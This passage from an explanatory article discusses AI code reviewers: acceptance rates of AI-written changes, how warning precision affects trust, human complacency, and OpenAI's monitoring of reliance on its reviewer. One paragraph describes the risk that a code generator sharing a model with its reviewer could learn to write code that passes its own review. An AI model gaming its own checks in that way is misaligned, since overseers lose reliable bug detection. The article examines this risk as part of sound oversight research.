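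In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) blame noisy comments for the failure of many AI-written changes. Projects accepted 45.2% of the changes that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those with only human comments. Of 98 abandoned changes with only automated comments, 60.2% had received mostly "noise", meaning that fewer than about a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems.

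This is weak evidence that false alarms kept the changes from being accepted. The researchers didn't measure noise in the comments on accepted changes, so those comments may have been just as noisy. People may also choose to review changes that already look promising. A comment that contains the word "crash" can also be wrong.

### What a clean review means

The absence of a warning also affects what people do. In the example at the start of this section, the critic raises no warning on 84 of the 100 changes, and 3 of those 84 have a serious bug. A change that gets no warning therefore has a 3.6% chance of having a serious bug, compared with 10% before the review.

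Favouring precision makes a review without warnings less reassuring. Suppose a setting that warns less readily flags only 4 of the 10 faulty changes and 1 of the 90 clean ones. Then 80% of its warnings are right, and programmers will probably trust the critic more. But 6 of the 95 changes it doesn't flag, or 6.3%, have a serious bug.

People may check less carefully when they have a critic. Suppose human reviewers catch 8 of the 10 bugs on their own. If they add the first critic and keep reading everything just as carefully, they should catch most of the 3 bugs it misses, so fewer than one will get through on average, assuming those 3 are no harder for people to find than the others. If they instead read only the changes with warnings, all 3 get through, or 6 with the cautious setting, which is worse than the 2 that get through without a critic.

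Trębacz said in 2025 that people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer's approval. The company monitors this reliance by tracking how often accepted changes later need a bug fix, and Trębacz and colleagues report that such fixes had become less common. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's code-writing models were also changing, so the reviewer may not be the only cause.

OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, which might learn to write code that passes its own review. Trębacz and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth reporting in Codex's code and in human code. They found it similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that no direct measurement of the risk exists. If the reviewer found fewer problems in Codex's code, the code might have improved, or its bugs might have become harder for that reviewer to see.

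A second AI reviewer may help less than expected, since the eight models that reviewed conference papers overlooked many of the same weaknesses. Human attention is more useful where AI reviewers are known to be weak. Cloudflare lists three such areas: whether a change suits the system's overall design, whether it breaks other systems that depend on it, and whether it has bugs that appear only when events happen in a particular order. An AI review that finds no problems is little reason to skip these checks.
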